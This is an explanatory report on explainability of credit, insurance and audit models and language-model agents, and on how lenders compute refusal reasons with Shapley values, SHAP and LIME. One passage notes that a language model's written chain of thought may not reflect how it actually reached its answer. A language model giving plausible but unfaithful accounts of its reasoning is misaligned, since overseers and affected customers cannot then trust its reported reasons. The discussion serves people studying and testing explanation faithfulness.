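# Explainability of statistical models, language models and agentic systems, and how much explanation a material decision needs

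## What an explanation is, who needs it and when a decision is material

Explainability is the extent to which someone can tell a human why an automated system produced a given output. Banks, insurers and auditors use such systems to score borrowers, assess claims and find unusual bookkeeping entries. Eventually someone asks for the reasons, whether a customer, an employee who has to act on the output, an internal reviewer or the firm's supervisory authority. The kind of system affects how much the firm can explain, while how much it should be able to explain depends on the consequences of the decision, which bankers and accountants discuss as materiality.

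### Three kinds of system

Lenders usually score loan applications with a statistical model, trained on tables of past cases to predict a single quantity, here the chance of default. The model takes a few dozen named inputs, such as income, existing debt and missed payments. In the simplest version, a scorecard, each input adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and anyone with the card can redo the sum. Newer scoring models are much harder to follow. The Actuaries Institute's *Considerations for AI adoption* (2026), a technical paper for Australian actuaries, contrasts the profession's traditional models, whose parameters a practitioner can read, with newer ones that are in effect black boxes. But the inputs to a newer scoring model are still named, so a reviewer can raise the applicant's income, rerun the model with everything else unchanged and see how far the score moves.

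A language model, a neural network that generates text piece by piece from a prompt, has no such short list. Its input is whatever text someone types, and its answer depends on billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early and now modest example, had 175 billion, none of them labelled "income" or anything similar. At each step the network assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and picks at random among the likely ones. The same input can therefore yield different outputs, as *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) points out. If an insurer's model gives "covered" a probability of 0.6 and "excluded" 0.4 at the decisive word, ten identical enquiries will produce, on average, six answers of "covered" and four of "excluded". A developer can remove most of this variation by making the model always choose the most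 likely word, but the parameters remain just as hard to interpret.

An agentic system pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools or act on other systems, usually with a language model at its core. To settle a complaint, for example, it might read the customer's account, conclude that a fee was wrong, refund it and write to the customer. Each language-model answer or action feeds the next, and the Actuaries Institute warns that errors can spread along this chain and do harm before any human looks. If each step in a ten-step task has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60% (0.95 to the tenth power). Real errors are not independent, since an early mistake can cause later ones, and a capable agent may also catch and repair a mistake. To explain a bad result, someone has to find the step where it went wrong. They need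 a trace for this, which is the recorded sequence of the system's inputs, tool calls, intermediate outputs and actions.

The three kinds of system overlap. An agent can call an ordinary credit-scoring model as one of its tools, and explaining a refusal to a customer may then involve the agent, its language model and the scoring model.

### "Why" and "how"

There is no agreed definition of explainability, even among financial regulators. US agencies have defined it as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD, whose principles put the customer first, asks whether the people affected can understand how the system reached its outcome. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, surveyed these definitions and chose to distinguish explainability from interpretability. In their terms, explainability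 is how far someone can explain to a human why a model produced a given output. Interpretability is how far a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at that output.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat every interpretable model as explainable, but not every explainable model as interpretable. A small decision tree is inherently interpretable because a reader can follow its branches ("if income is below this, and debt above that, refuse") and see both how and why it reached its output. Nobody can follow the computation of a deep neural network in that way, but someone may still be able to describe its behaviour well enough to give a reason for a particular output. Both properties come in degrees, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent". How much is enough depends on the context and on who is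 asking. Interpretability also depends on the model's size. The paper cites research suggesting that people can hold only about seven rules or nodes in mind, so a tree with thousands of branches is readable in principle but hardly at all in practice.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigns the two questions the other way round. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk management framework, explainability covers "how" a system made a decision, and interpretability covers "why" it did so and what the decision means for the user. A third term, transparency, covers "what happened". NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change. A software vendor that promises explainability must give the buyer a description of the mechanism under NIST's definition, but a reason for the output under the Financial Stability Institute's. These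 are different documents and may require different engineering.

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), agrees with the Financial Stability Institute on this. Its *AI in audit* (2025) ties explainability to whether people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, and expressly not to whether they can see its inner workings. For tools that rely on neural networks, it accepts approximate explanations of how inputs influence outputs.

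### Whole models, single outputs and reasons that only sound right

Explanations can also be global, describing how a model behaves in general, or local, identifying what drove one output. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has never missed a payment because she has almost no credit history. She needs a local explanation, because a global one showing that missed payments outweigh everything else in the loan score across the lender's customers would not help her understand the refusal. But a reviewer who reads fifty local explanations can easily miss a fault that affects only other cases.

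Feature attribution gives each input a share of the model's output, often using Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs could be added. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. When nobody can read the model directly, both are post hoc explanations, computed from the model's behaviour after the decision.

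An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person who hears it, and faithful if it reports what actually determined the output. It can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a model refuses an applicant mainly because of his postcode, but the lender writes to him that his income was too low. He believes this because his income is in fact low. A reviewer can test the stated reason by raising the income in the application and running the model again. If the score hardly moves, low income was probably not the reason for the refusal. The test is not conclusive because inputs interact, and income might matter a good deal at another address.

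That check is easy for a statistical model. It is harder for a language model, because the stated reason is itself generated text. Many current models write out a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer, and it often reads like a careful person's notes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that it need not reflect how the model reached its conclusion, and the Actuaries Institute holds that the model remains opaque even when its reasoning steps are visible. On either view, a chain of thought may sometimes be faithful, but the fact that it reads well is very weak evidence that it is. Researchers have also tried to examine the inner workings directly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, that traced part of the path from one prompt to the response, which partly addresses what they call the "how" question for that output.

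Post hoc methods for statistical models can misrepresent the model, and a small change in the data can produce a drastically different explanation. No generally accepted measure exists of whether an explanation is correct or complete. This favours plausibility over faithfulness, because any reader can judge plausibility immediately, while testing faithfulness takes experiments.

### Who asks, and what for

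The person affected by a decision wants to contest it or to do better next time. Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome when a firm relies on a contract or on consent to make certain fully automated decisions. The two aims call for somewhat different information. A counterfactual works well for someone who wants to improve, such as being told that the bank would have approved the mortgage if average debt had been 15 per cent lower. Someone who suspects a mistake needs to know which facts the firm held and used, because a counterfactual about debt will not reveal that the firm also recorded a default by someone else with the same name.

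The user is the employee or professional who receives the output and must decide whether to rely on it. In an FRC example, an audit firm requires that its teams can see which features of a bookkeeping entry made a tool flag it as unusual, because the follow-up work depends on the reason. Users' understanding can also matter legally. In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says that for human involvement in a decision to be meaningful, the reviewer should have the authority to alter the decision and enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs and limitations. A clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen does not meet that standard, and the law may then treat the decision as wholly automated.

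Validators, the specialists who check a model before and during its use, look for faults, as do auditors when they examine a firm's models rather than using a tool of their own. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which it issued with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, calls for "effective challenge": critical analysis by people with the expertise to question a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Validators examine the model's design and compare its outputs with what later happened. They therefore have more use for an explanation that exposes odd behaviour than for one that reassures, and they mostly want the global view.

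To hold a firm to account, a supervisor has to establish whether the firm complies with its obligations and whether its managers understand what they are running. When firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or the Swiss supervisor FINMA, FINMA looked more closely at explainability, including what drove an application's results and how the application behaved under different conditions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe, however, that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences. A technical file that satisfies a supervisor can be useless to a policyholder. A two-sentence letter can help the policyholder but contains nothing a validator can test.

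### Three senses of "material"

The word "material" has its most settled meaning in accounting. The IFRS Foundation, the body responsible for the international accounting standards, defines information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably influence the decisions of the main users of a company's accounts. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (updated September 2025), the UK auditing standard on materiality, uses the same idea. Banking supervisors use the word to mean something else, and data protection law has a threshold with a similar purpose but doesn't use the word.

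| Field | What makes something material | What the test applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | The size of the exposure that depends on the model, together with the model's purpose | A model |
| Audit | A misstatement that could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who use the financial statements | A set of accounts |
| Data protection | A legal effect on a person, or a similarly significant one | A decision about a person |

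In the banking sense of materiality, exposure is often a number, such as the size of the portfolio that a model affects. Purpose requires judgement, and the Federal Reserve generally ranks models that help to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk above models that do neither. The guidance treats complexity as part of inherent risk, not materiality, and a bank weighs both to determine the model's overall risk. An opaque model can therefore be immaterial if it has little effect on decisions, while a simple scorecard is highly material if a bank uses it for a large mortgage portfolio.

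Auditors often start with a percentage when deciding what is material. One example in the FRC standard is five per cent of profit before tax, which is £1 million for a manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of £20 million. A smaller misstatement can still be material because of its nature, and several small ones can add up to a material amount. Under the standard, auditors consider the users of the accounts as a group, not the effect on any particular individual.

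Data protection law is concerned with the effect on that individual. The UK's version of the rules changed on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*) but keeps the same two-part threshold. The ICO gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect, and says a video service's recommendation of what to watch next typically falls short. A decision that is trivial for most people may seriously affect a child or someone already at risk. A firm that cannot reliably identify those people should, in the ICO's view, apply the safeguards to everyone.

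The three tests can give opposite results for the same event. If a bank's system automatically refuses a customer a £3,000 loan, the sum is negligible beside the bank's portfolio and no reader of its accounts would care, but the refusal is significant for the customer. A model that estimates the bank's exposure to interest rates may be highly material to the bank and its auditors without deciding anything about any person. So a firm that decides how much to explain by portfolio size alone will study the models for its largest portfolios closely and may still be unable to explain the refusal adequately to the customer. The banking test applies to a model and leads the firm towards global explanations, whereas the data protection test applies to a decision, and a person who wants to contest a decision needs a faithful local explanation.

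## A refused loan: how feature influence is calculated and turned into reasons

A US lender that refuses a loan because of a score must give the applicant the main reasons. If the lender uses a scorecard, an employee can find them by looking for the lines where the applicant lost the most points. More complex models have no such lines, so the lender needs another way to calculate how much each input contributed. A common starting point is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the gain is the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and a comparison group's.

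### One refusal, two inputs

Suppose a model predicts the risk of default from two facts: whether an applicant has high debt and whether she has missed a payment. The predicted risk is 40% with both, 20% with high debt only, 16% with a missed payment only and 4% with neither. The lender grants a loan only if the predicted risk is below 18%, so it refuses an applicant who has both.

How much of her risk comes from the debt? High debt adds 16 points for someone with a clean payment record (from 4% to 20%) but 24 points for someone who has missed a payment (from 16% to 40%). The answer depends on which of the two facts one counts first. Shapley's solution is to try every order and take the average. For input *k* out of *K* inputs, the formula is:

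$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,K\}\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*S* is a set of inputs counted before *k*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in it. The value *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the inputs in *S* are fixed at the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in a reference population, the group of cases used for comparison. The term in square brackets is the change in that average when *k* is added to *S*. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *k*. With two inputs, *k* comes first in half the orders and second in the other half, so the fraction is one half in both cases.

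The reference population is all the lender's applicants. Half have high debt and a quarter have missed a payment, independently of each other. With these proportions, the average predicted risk is 16%. If the lender sets debt to "high" and lets the payment record vary as it does among applicants, the average rises to 25% (a quarter of 40 plus three quarters of 20). If it sets only the missed payment, the average is 28%. If it sets both, the result is the applicant's own predicted risk of 40%.

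- Debt adds 9 points when it comes first (25 − 16) and 12 when it comes second (40 − 28), so its Shapley value is 10.5 points.
- The missed payment adds 12 points when it comes first (28 − 16) and 15 when it comes second (40 − 25), so its Shapley value is 13.5 points.

The two add up to 24 points, the whole distance from 16% to 40%, and the missed payment is the main reason.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that divides the total while meeting a short list of conditions. For example, an input that never changes the prediction must get nothing, and two inputs with identical effects must get equal shares. This is an advantage over ad hoc rules, but the proof takes *v* as given, and *v* depends on a reference population that someone still has to choose.

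### Compared with whom?

The 18% cutoff affects the calculation if the lender compares the applicant only with people it approved. None of them has high debt, since that alone puts the risk at 20%, above the cutoff. A quarter have missed a payment, and the group's average risk is 7%. If the lender changes only debt to "high" in all their records, the average rises to 25%; if it changes only the payment record to "missed", the average rises to 16%.

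Debt now adds 18 points when it comes first (25 − 7) and 24 when it comes second (40 − 16), an average of 21. The missed payment adds 9 (16 − 7) or 15 (40 − 25), an average of 12. Debt has become the main reason, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Narrower comparisons give different figures again:

| Reference population | Its average risk | Points for high debt | Points for the missed payment |
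|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 16% | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Approved applicants | 7% | 21 | 12 |
| Approved applicants nearest the cutoff (missed payment, no high debt) | 16% | 24 | 0 |
| Best possible applicant (neither problem) | 4% | 20 | 16 |

Comparing the applicant with all applicants helps an analyst see why she looks riskier than usual. Missed payments are rarer than high debt among applicants, so her missed payment makes her stand out more. But the applicant wants to know why the lender refused her when it approved others, so it is better to compare her with the approved group. Her risk would be 16% without the high debt, and she would get the loan, but it would be 20% without the missed payment, and the lender would still refuse her. If the lender named the missed payment as the main reason, it would be pointing her to a problem that she could have avoided and still been refused.

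Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, go further and favour a comparison close to the approval line. They argue that a refusal notice should show applicants where they fell short of qualifying, and that a comparison with someone far above the line makes this less clear. Lenders seem to do the opposite. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, say in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that the reference point is commonly set at or near the best values of every input. Such a comparison can pick out a weakness that most approved customers share. They also see difficulties with using the nearest point on the approval line, because the line is itself an estimate and the nearest point differs from one applicant to the next, which makes the method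 hard to explain to many customers.

A lender that explains refusals by comparing applicants with people who were only just approved must still choose which of those people to use, and that choice can change the main reason it gives. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records in which they knew every applicant's true risk, trained a model on them and refused the riskiest 20%. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each applicant with 50 people from a narrow band just on the approved side of the cutoff. They selected the 50 either at random or by taking the people whose records the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. Switching between these methods changed the main reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping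 the same comparison group, changed it for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group therefore affected the main reason far more often than the model's errors did.

One of their applicants had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The random group also used 53% of their limits on average, but only 54% of them had any late payments, so lateness explained the whole gap in score and card use explained none of it. Everyone in the similar group had been late with a payment, but on average they used only 27% of their limits. In that comparison, card use was the largest factor and contributed nearly twice as much as lateness. They picked this applicant because the change was unusually large. Either answer correctly describes a particular comparison, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one.

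### Regression coefficients, SHAP and LIME

A plain regression doesn't require averaging over orders, because it is a sum of inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. An input's contribution to the gap is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. This product is the same in every order, so it is also the Shapley value. The coefficient alone is only a global explanation, and explaining one refusal requires the product.

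The method is more complicated when inputs interact. The model in the loan example amounts to a regression with four terms: 4 points for everyone, 16 for high debt, 12 for a missed payment and 8 more for having both. These numbers are easy to read, but the last 8 points belong to neither input alone. When the applicant is compared with the best possible applicant, the Shapley calculation gives half of those 8 points to each input, so debt gets 20 points and the missed payment gets 16. Nair and colleagues derive the same equal split from first principles for two inputs, then show that it is a special case of Shapley's formula.

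Lenders typically fit such models in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no default, and Nair and colleagues prefer to split the gap on that scale. In the loan example, this changes the sizes of the contributions but not their order. The missed payment still contributes most when the comparison is with all applicants, and debt still contributes most when it is with approved applicants.

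A real model may have 30 inputs, which can form over a billion different subsets. SHAP (short for "Shapley additive explanations"), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for estimating the values without trying them all. The general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, works like this:

1. The analyst chooses a background sample to stand for the reference population, perhaps a few hundred past applicants.
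2. The program picks a subset of inputs, sets them to the refused applicant's values in every background record, leaves the other inputs as they are, runs the model on the resulting records and averages the predictions. This gives an estimate of *v* for that subset.
3. It repeats this for a sample of subsets, usually a few thousand.
4. It fits a linear regression that predicts these averages from which inputs were in the subset. For a subset of *s* inputs out of *m*, the weight is proportional to 1 divided by *s*(*m* − *s*) times the number of subsets of that size. Very small and very large subsets therefore count most, as they show most clearly what a single input does.
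5. The coefficients of this regression are the estimated Shapley values, and the program forces them to add up to the gap between the applicant and the background sample.

In the loan example, with all applicants as the comparison group, debt alone raises the average by 9 points and the missed payment alone raises it by 12. That makes 21, but the two contributions must add up to 24. The regression gives the two subsets equal weight, so it splits the remaining 3 points evenly and produces 10.5 and 13.5, as before. When there are many inputs and the regression uses only a sample of subsets, the result is an approximation. Tree SHAP, a faster version for models built from decision trees, uses the trees' branches to calculate the averages directly.

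Step 2 can fill in the unknown inputs in two ways. Lundberg and Lee originally defined *v* as the expected prediction given the known inputs, which means filling in the others from people who resemble the applicant on the known ones. This is hard to compute, so many programs fill them in without regard to resemblance, as the steps above do. The two methods agree when inputs are independent, but otherwise they can differ. If a model ignores postcode but people in certain postcodes tend to have high debt, learning the postcode changes the expected prediction, so the original definition can give postcode a share of the score even though the model never used it. The simpler method gives postcode no share, but it can produce applicants who could not exist, such as someone with a small total debt and an enormous card balance.

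Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") in 2016. It generates many variations on the refused applicant, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear regression to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to her. The explanation consists of the regression's coefficients rather than shares of a gap. In the loan example there are only four possible applicants. If LIME gives the refused applicant's profile a weight of 1 and halves the weight for each fact that differs, the coefficients are 21.3 points for high debt and 17.3 for the missed payment. With equal weights they would be 20 and 16.

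LIME therefore needs no reference population, but someone has to decide how to generate the variations and how quickly their weight should fall with distance. The coefficients describe how the prediction changes near the applicant and need not add up to her distance from anyone else. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for refusal notices because, if the refused applicant and the approved comparison are far apart, a straight line fitted around one may be badly wrong at the other.

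An ordinary regression's coefficients define the model itself. A LIME coefficient looks similar but belongs to a second, simpler model that approximates the model being explained near one data point.

### What the lender has to tell the applicant

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for "adverse action". This includes refusing an application, reducing existing credit and declining to raise a limit. Congress added the requirement to the Act in 1976 because it thought lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and be able to correct errors.

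A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade group America's Credit Unions, notes that under Regulation B a lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

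The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, explains this part of the rule in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see why it matters. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender has to list it as a reason. The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, but the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough, even though "too short a period of residence" would be more informative.

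Some lenders use a score for one stage of the decision and human judgement for another. The reasons for a refusal must then come from the stage the applicant failed. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an employee then refused the loan, Shapley values for the score would be the wrong explanation, even if they were accurate. A different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to disclose the "key factors" that lowered the applicant's credit score, but these explain only the score, and the lender must still give the reasons for its own decision.

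### Choosing the principal reasons

The commentary does not require a particular method but gives two examples. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to either. On a scorecard, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the reference group's average points, so both examples are Shapley calculations that differ only in the reference group.

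In the loan example, the choice of comparison group changes which reason ranks first. The missed payment ranks first when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but debt accounts for the entire difference when she is compared with those who just passed. With only two possible reasons, the lender could list both and do little harm. With 30 inputs and a customary limit of four reasons, the comparison group can determine which ones the applicant is told. In either case, the notice names the factors but not how many points each contributed.

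Nair and colleagues work through a more realistic case, using 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten inputs each. They trained a neural network to predict default and constrained it so that, for example, more overdue accounts could never reduce the predicted risk. Without such a constraint, a lender could end up citing good conduct as a reason for refusal. The researchers refused anyone with a predicted risk above 25% and compared refused applicants with a single favourable profile whose risk was 1.6%. With ten inputs and one reference profile, the exact calculation needs only 1,024 runs of the model, one for each way of combining the applicant's values with the profile's.

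The first refused applicant had a predicted risk of 29.4%. A short credit history accounted for about 60% of the gap in log odds, recent credit enquiries for 31%, and enquiries over a longer period for 6%. The second applicant's risk was 85.8%. Three of the four largest contributions to this applicant's gap measured much the same problem: accounts 30 days overdue (31%), the total amount overdue (29%) and a second count of overdue accounts (17%). The fourth was credit history, at 26.5%. A notice listing these four would have given late payment as a reason three times. Grouping related inputs and recalculating removed this repetition. Late payment then accounted for 76% of the gap and credit history for 30%. Together they exceed 100% because other groups counted slightly in the applicant's favour.

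Grouping also avoids some impossible mixtures of two people's records, but it gives a less specific answer. Sudjianto (who also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper) and Burakov note that a large contribution from a group containing card balance, credit limit and the ratio between them does not establish which of the three the lender should name. Adding up the fields' separate SHAP values does not generally give the group's value, so a lender has to choose the groups before running the calculation.

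Dividing joint effects equally can also keep an important factor out of the notice. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 units of log odds but add nothing separately, while late payments independently add 3 and credit enquiries 2.5. The Shapley calculation gives 2 units each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. But correcting card use alone would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender's record of card use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would include card use, but it could still be left out if the model had more inputs.

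Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone avoids this problem but fails in the opposite case, where a model applies a penalty if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one then changes nothing, so neither is blamed for a penalty that may have decided the case. Shanklin and colleagues want lenders to justify whichever ranking they choose by the notice's purpose, but do not propose a replacement. For an applicant looking for errors, that seems to favour checking both calculations and naming any factor that is large in either, although this makes the list longer.

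All these methods explain the applicant's score rather than the applicant's risk. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, revolving credit (balances, limits and card use) contributed 0.42 units of log odds to the average refused applicant's gap in score. But adding revolving credit to the rest of the record raised the estimated risk by only 0.19 units on average, because late payments and enquiries had already revealed much of the same financial stress. A risk analyst may care more about the second figure, but the first is the relevant one for the notice because the lender must by law report the factors it scored.

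### The circulars and the 2026 rule

None of the rules above was written with neural networks in mind, and for a time the CFPB published guidance on how they applied. When it announced Circular 2022-03 in May 2022, the CFPB (2022) said that existing law required lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal even if they relied on complex algorithms. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the duty applied even when the model was so opaque that the lender could not accurately identify the reasons. On this reading, a lender cannot lawfully use a model to refuse people if it cannot explain the model's refusals.

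Circular 2023-03 followed in September 2023 and covered the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample notices. The CFPB (2023) concluded that a lender using AI or a complex model could not rely on the checklist if the listed reasons did not accurately and specifically identify why it had refused the applicant. If the model had relied on a factor absent from the checklist, the lender had to name that factor rather than tick the closest item.

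The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The duty to give reasons remains in force because it rests on the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary, which the withdrawal did not change. The commentary requires accurate reasons that relate to the factors scored, and it contains no exception for complicated models. Lenders no longer have an explicit statement of how the regulator would apply those requirements to machine learning, and they may fear enforcement somewhat less.

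The bureau then changed Regulation B itself, in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, the rule removes liability for neutral practices that have a discriminatory effect, weakens the ban on discouraging people from applying, and all but ends special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups at for-profit lenders. Shanklin and colleagues note that it kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

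On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups in Massachusetts sued to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The October suit challenges the three changes and does not concern notices, so a lender's duty to give reasons should stay the same whoever wins.

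### What lenders actually use

There is little published evidence on how lenders choose their reasons. Nair and colleagues' description of a common reference point at or near the best values carries some weight because they worked on models inside a large bank, but they give no figures. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on their procedure. Shanklin and colleagues list other tools for producing refusal reasons, including ones from the online lender Upstart and the software firms H2O.ai and Fiddler, but found too little detail about them to analyse how they work.

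The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests Shapley values and LIME as tools that could accompany a complex model, but warns of their limitations, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary of its guidance. The guidance is for insurance rather than lending, and it doesn't require either tool. Wells Fargo has applied for a patent on its method, but the application doesn't show whether any loan applicant has received reasons chosen that way.

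## Tests of feature-influence explanations, and the case for simpler models

Even after a lender has chosen a comparison group, the reasons it gives depend on the method used to derive them from the model's behaviour. Researchers published the best-known tests of SHAP, LIME and similar methods between 2018 and 2022, and their findings remain the standard objections. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly explains the failures they found or adds to them. The tests repeatedly use two small public datasets, COMPAS and German Credit. COMPAS covers several thousand defendants and is named after a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants.

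### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal in which the applicant's bankruptcy favoured refusal according to one method and approval according to another.

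The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use gradients, which measure how fast the model's output changes as each input changes. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 inputs, than on COMPAS, which has seven. When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to 25 practitioners and academics, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary way of choosing between them, such as picking a favourite method, or no way at all.

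Two methods can rank features differently and both be correct, because they may measure different things. In the earlier loan example, LIME puts high debt first, while the Shapley comparison with all applicants puts the missed payment first. An applicant whose refusal letter names one main reason can't tell from the letter which of the two the lender calculated.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree. The lender would then get consistent reasons, but the agreement would no longer be much evidence that either method is faithful, because the model was trained to produce it.

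A researcher needs data with a known answer to find out which method is right. Alonso and Carbó generated artificial credit records at the Bank of Spain for *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions* (2022), which the journal *Computational Economics* published in November 2025. They controlled how much each input mattered and checked how well two popular techniques identified the relevant inputs, with varied results. However, a trained model may itself rely on the wrong inputs, and a faithful explanation of that model would then score badly on this test.

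### Similar applicants, different reasons

One method can also contradict itself. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how far an explanation can move when the input barely changes:

$$L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|E(x')-E(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

*E*(*x*) is the list of attributions for case *x*, and *x′* is any other case within a small distance ε of it. *L* is therefore the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. On a simple dataset with two inputs, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear model, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. In another test, a slight alteration to a photograph of a dog moved the model's confidence in the breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but greatly changed the explanation from a gradient method.

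The measure depends only on the worst neighbour, so typical neighbours may get similar explanations even when the value is high. If the model itself behaves erratically around an applicant, a faithful explanation has to be erratic too, so instability isn't always a fault of the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept this instability for someone debugging a model, who wants to see every influence, but they want steadier explanations for someone trying to understand what the model has learned about the world.

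Some instability comes from the explanation method rather than the model. LIME draws a new random set of variations each time it runs, so *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls it unstable by design. García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025) examined SHAP on a real credit risk database. Two versions of SHAP gave very similar results, even with correlated inputs. But a customer's explanation depended on the rest of the portfolio, so it could change while the customer's own record stayed the same.

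In the loan example, suppose a recession raises the share of applicants who have missed a payment from a quarter to a half. The model and the refused applicant haven't changed, and her predicted risk is still 40%, but the average risk among applicants is now 20%. Her high debt now accounts for 11 points of the 20-point gap and her missed payment for 9, so the main reason has switched from the missed payment to the debt.

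Retraining can have a similar effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, total debt and card balance tend to rise together, so a lender that trains its model twice may get one version that relies more on debt and another, equally accurate, that relies more on card balance. A faithful ranking has to put debt first for one version and card balance first for the other, but a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The proof is four lines long and has been checked by computer. The practical answer for a lender is to report such inputs as one group, as Nair and colleagues did with their three measures of late payment.

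### What would happen if the applicant changed something?

Applicants are likely to read a list of reasons as advice and, if the letter mentions card use, pay down the card. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of models, SHAP values cannot reliably show whether acting on a listed reason would change the model's decision.

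Their theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP. A method is complete, in a different sense from the one above, if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the reference population. A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each input, it gives each input the score it would get if that input's function were the whole model.

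A one-input example shows the problem. A model predicts risk from card use alone, and an applicant who uses 50% of her limit has a predicted risk of 20%. Half of the reference population uses 20% of its limit, with a risk of 5%, and the other half uses 80%, with a risk of 25%. The average is 15%, so any complete method must give card use 5 points. Now consider two models that fit all these figures:

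| Card use | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 45% | 18% | 22% |
| 50% (the applicant) | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 22% | 18% |
| 80% | 25% | 25% |
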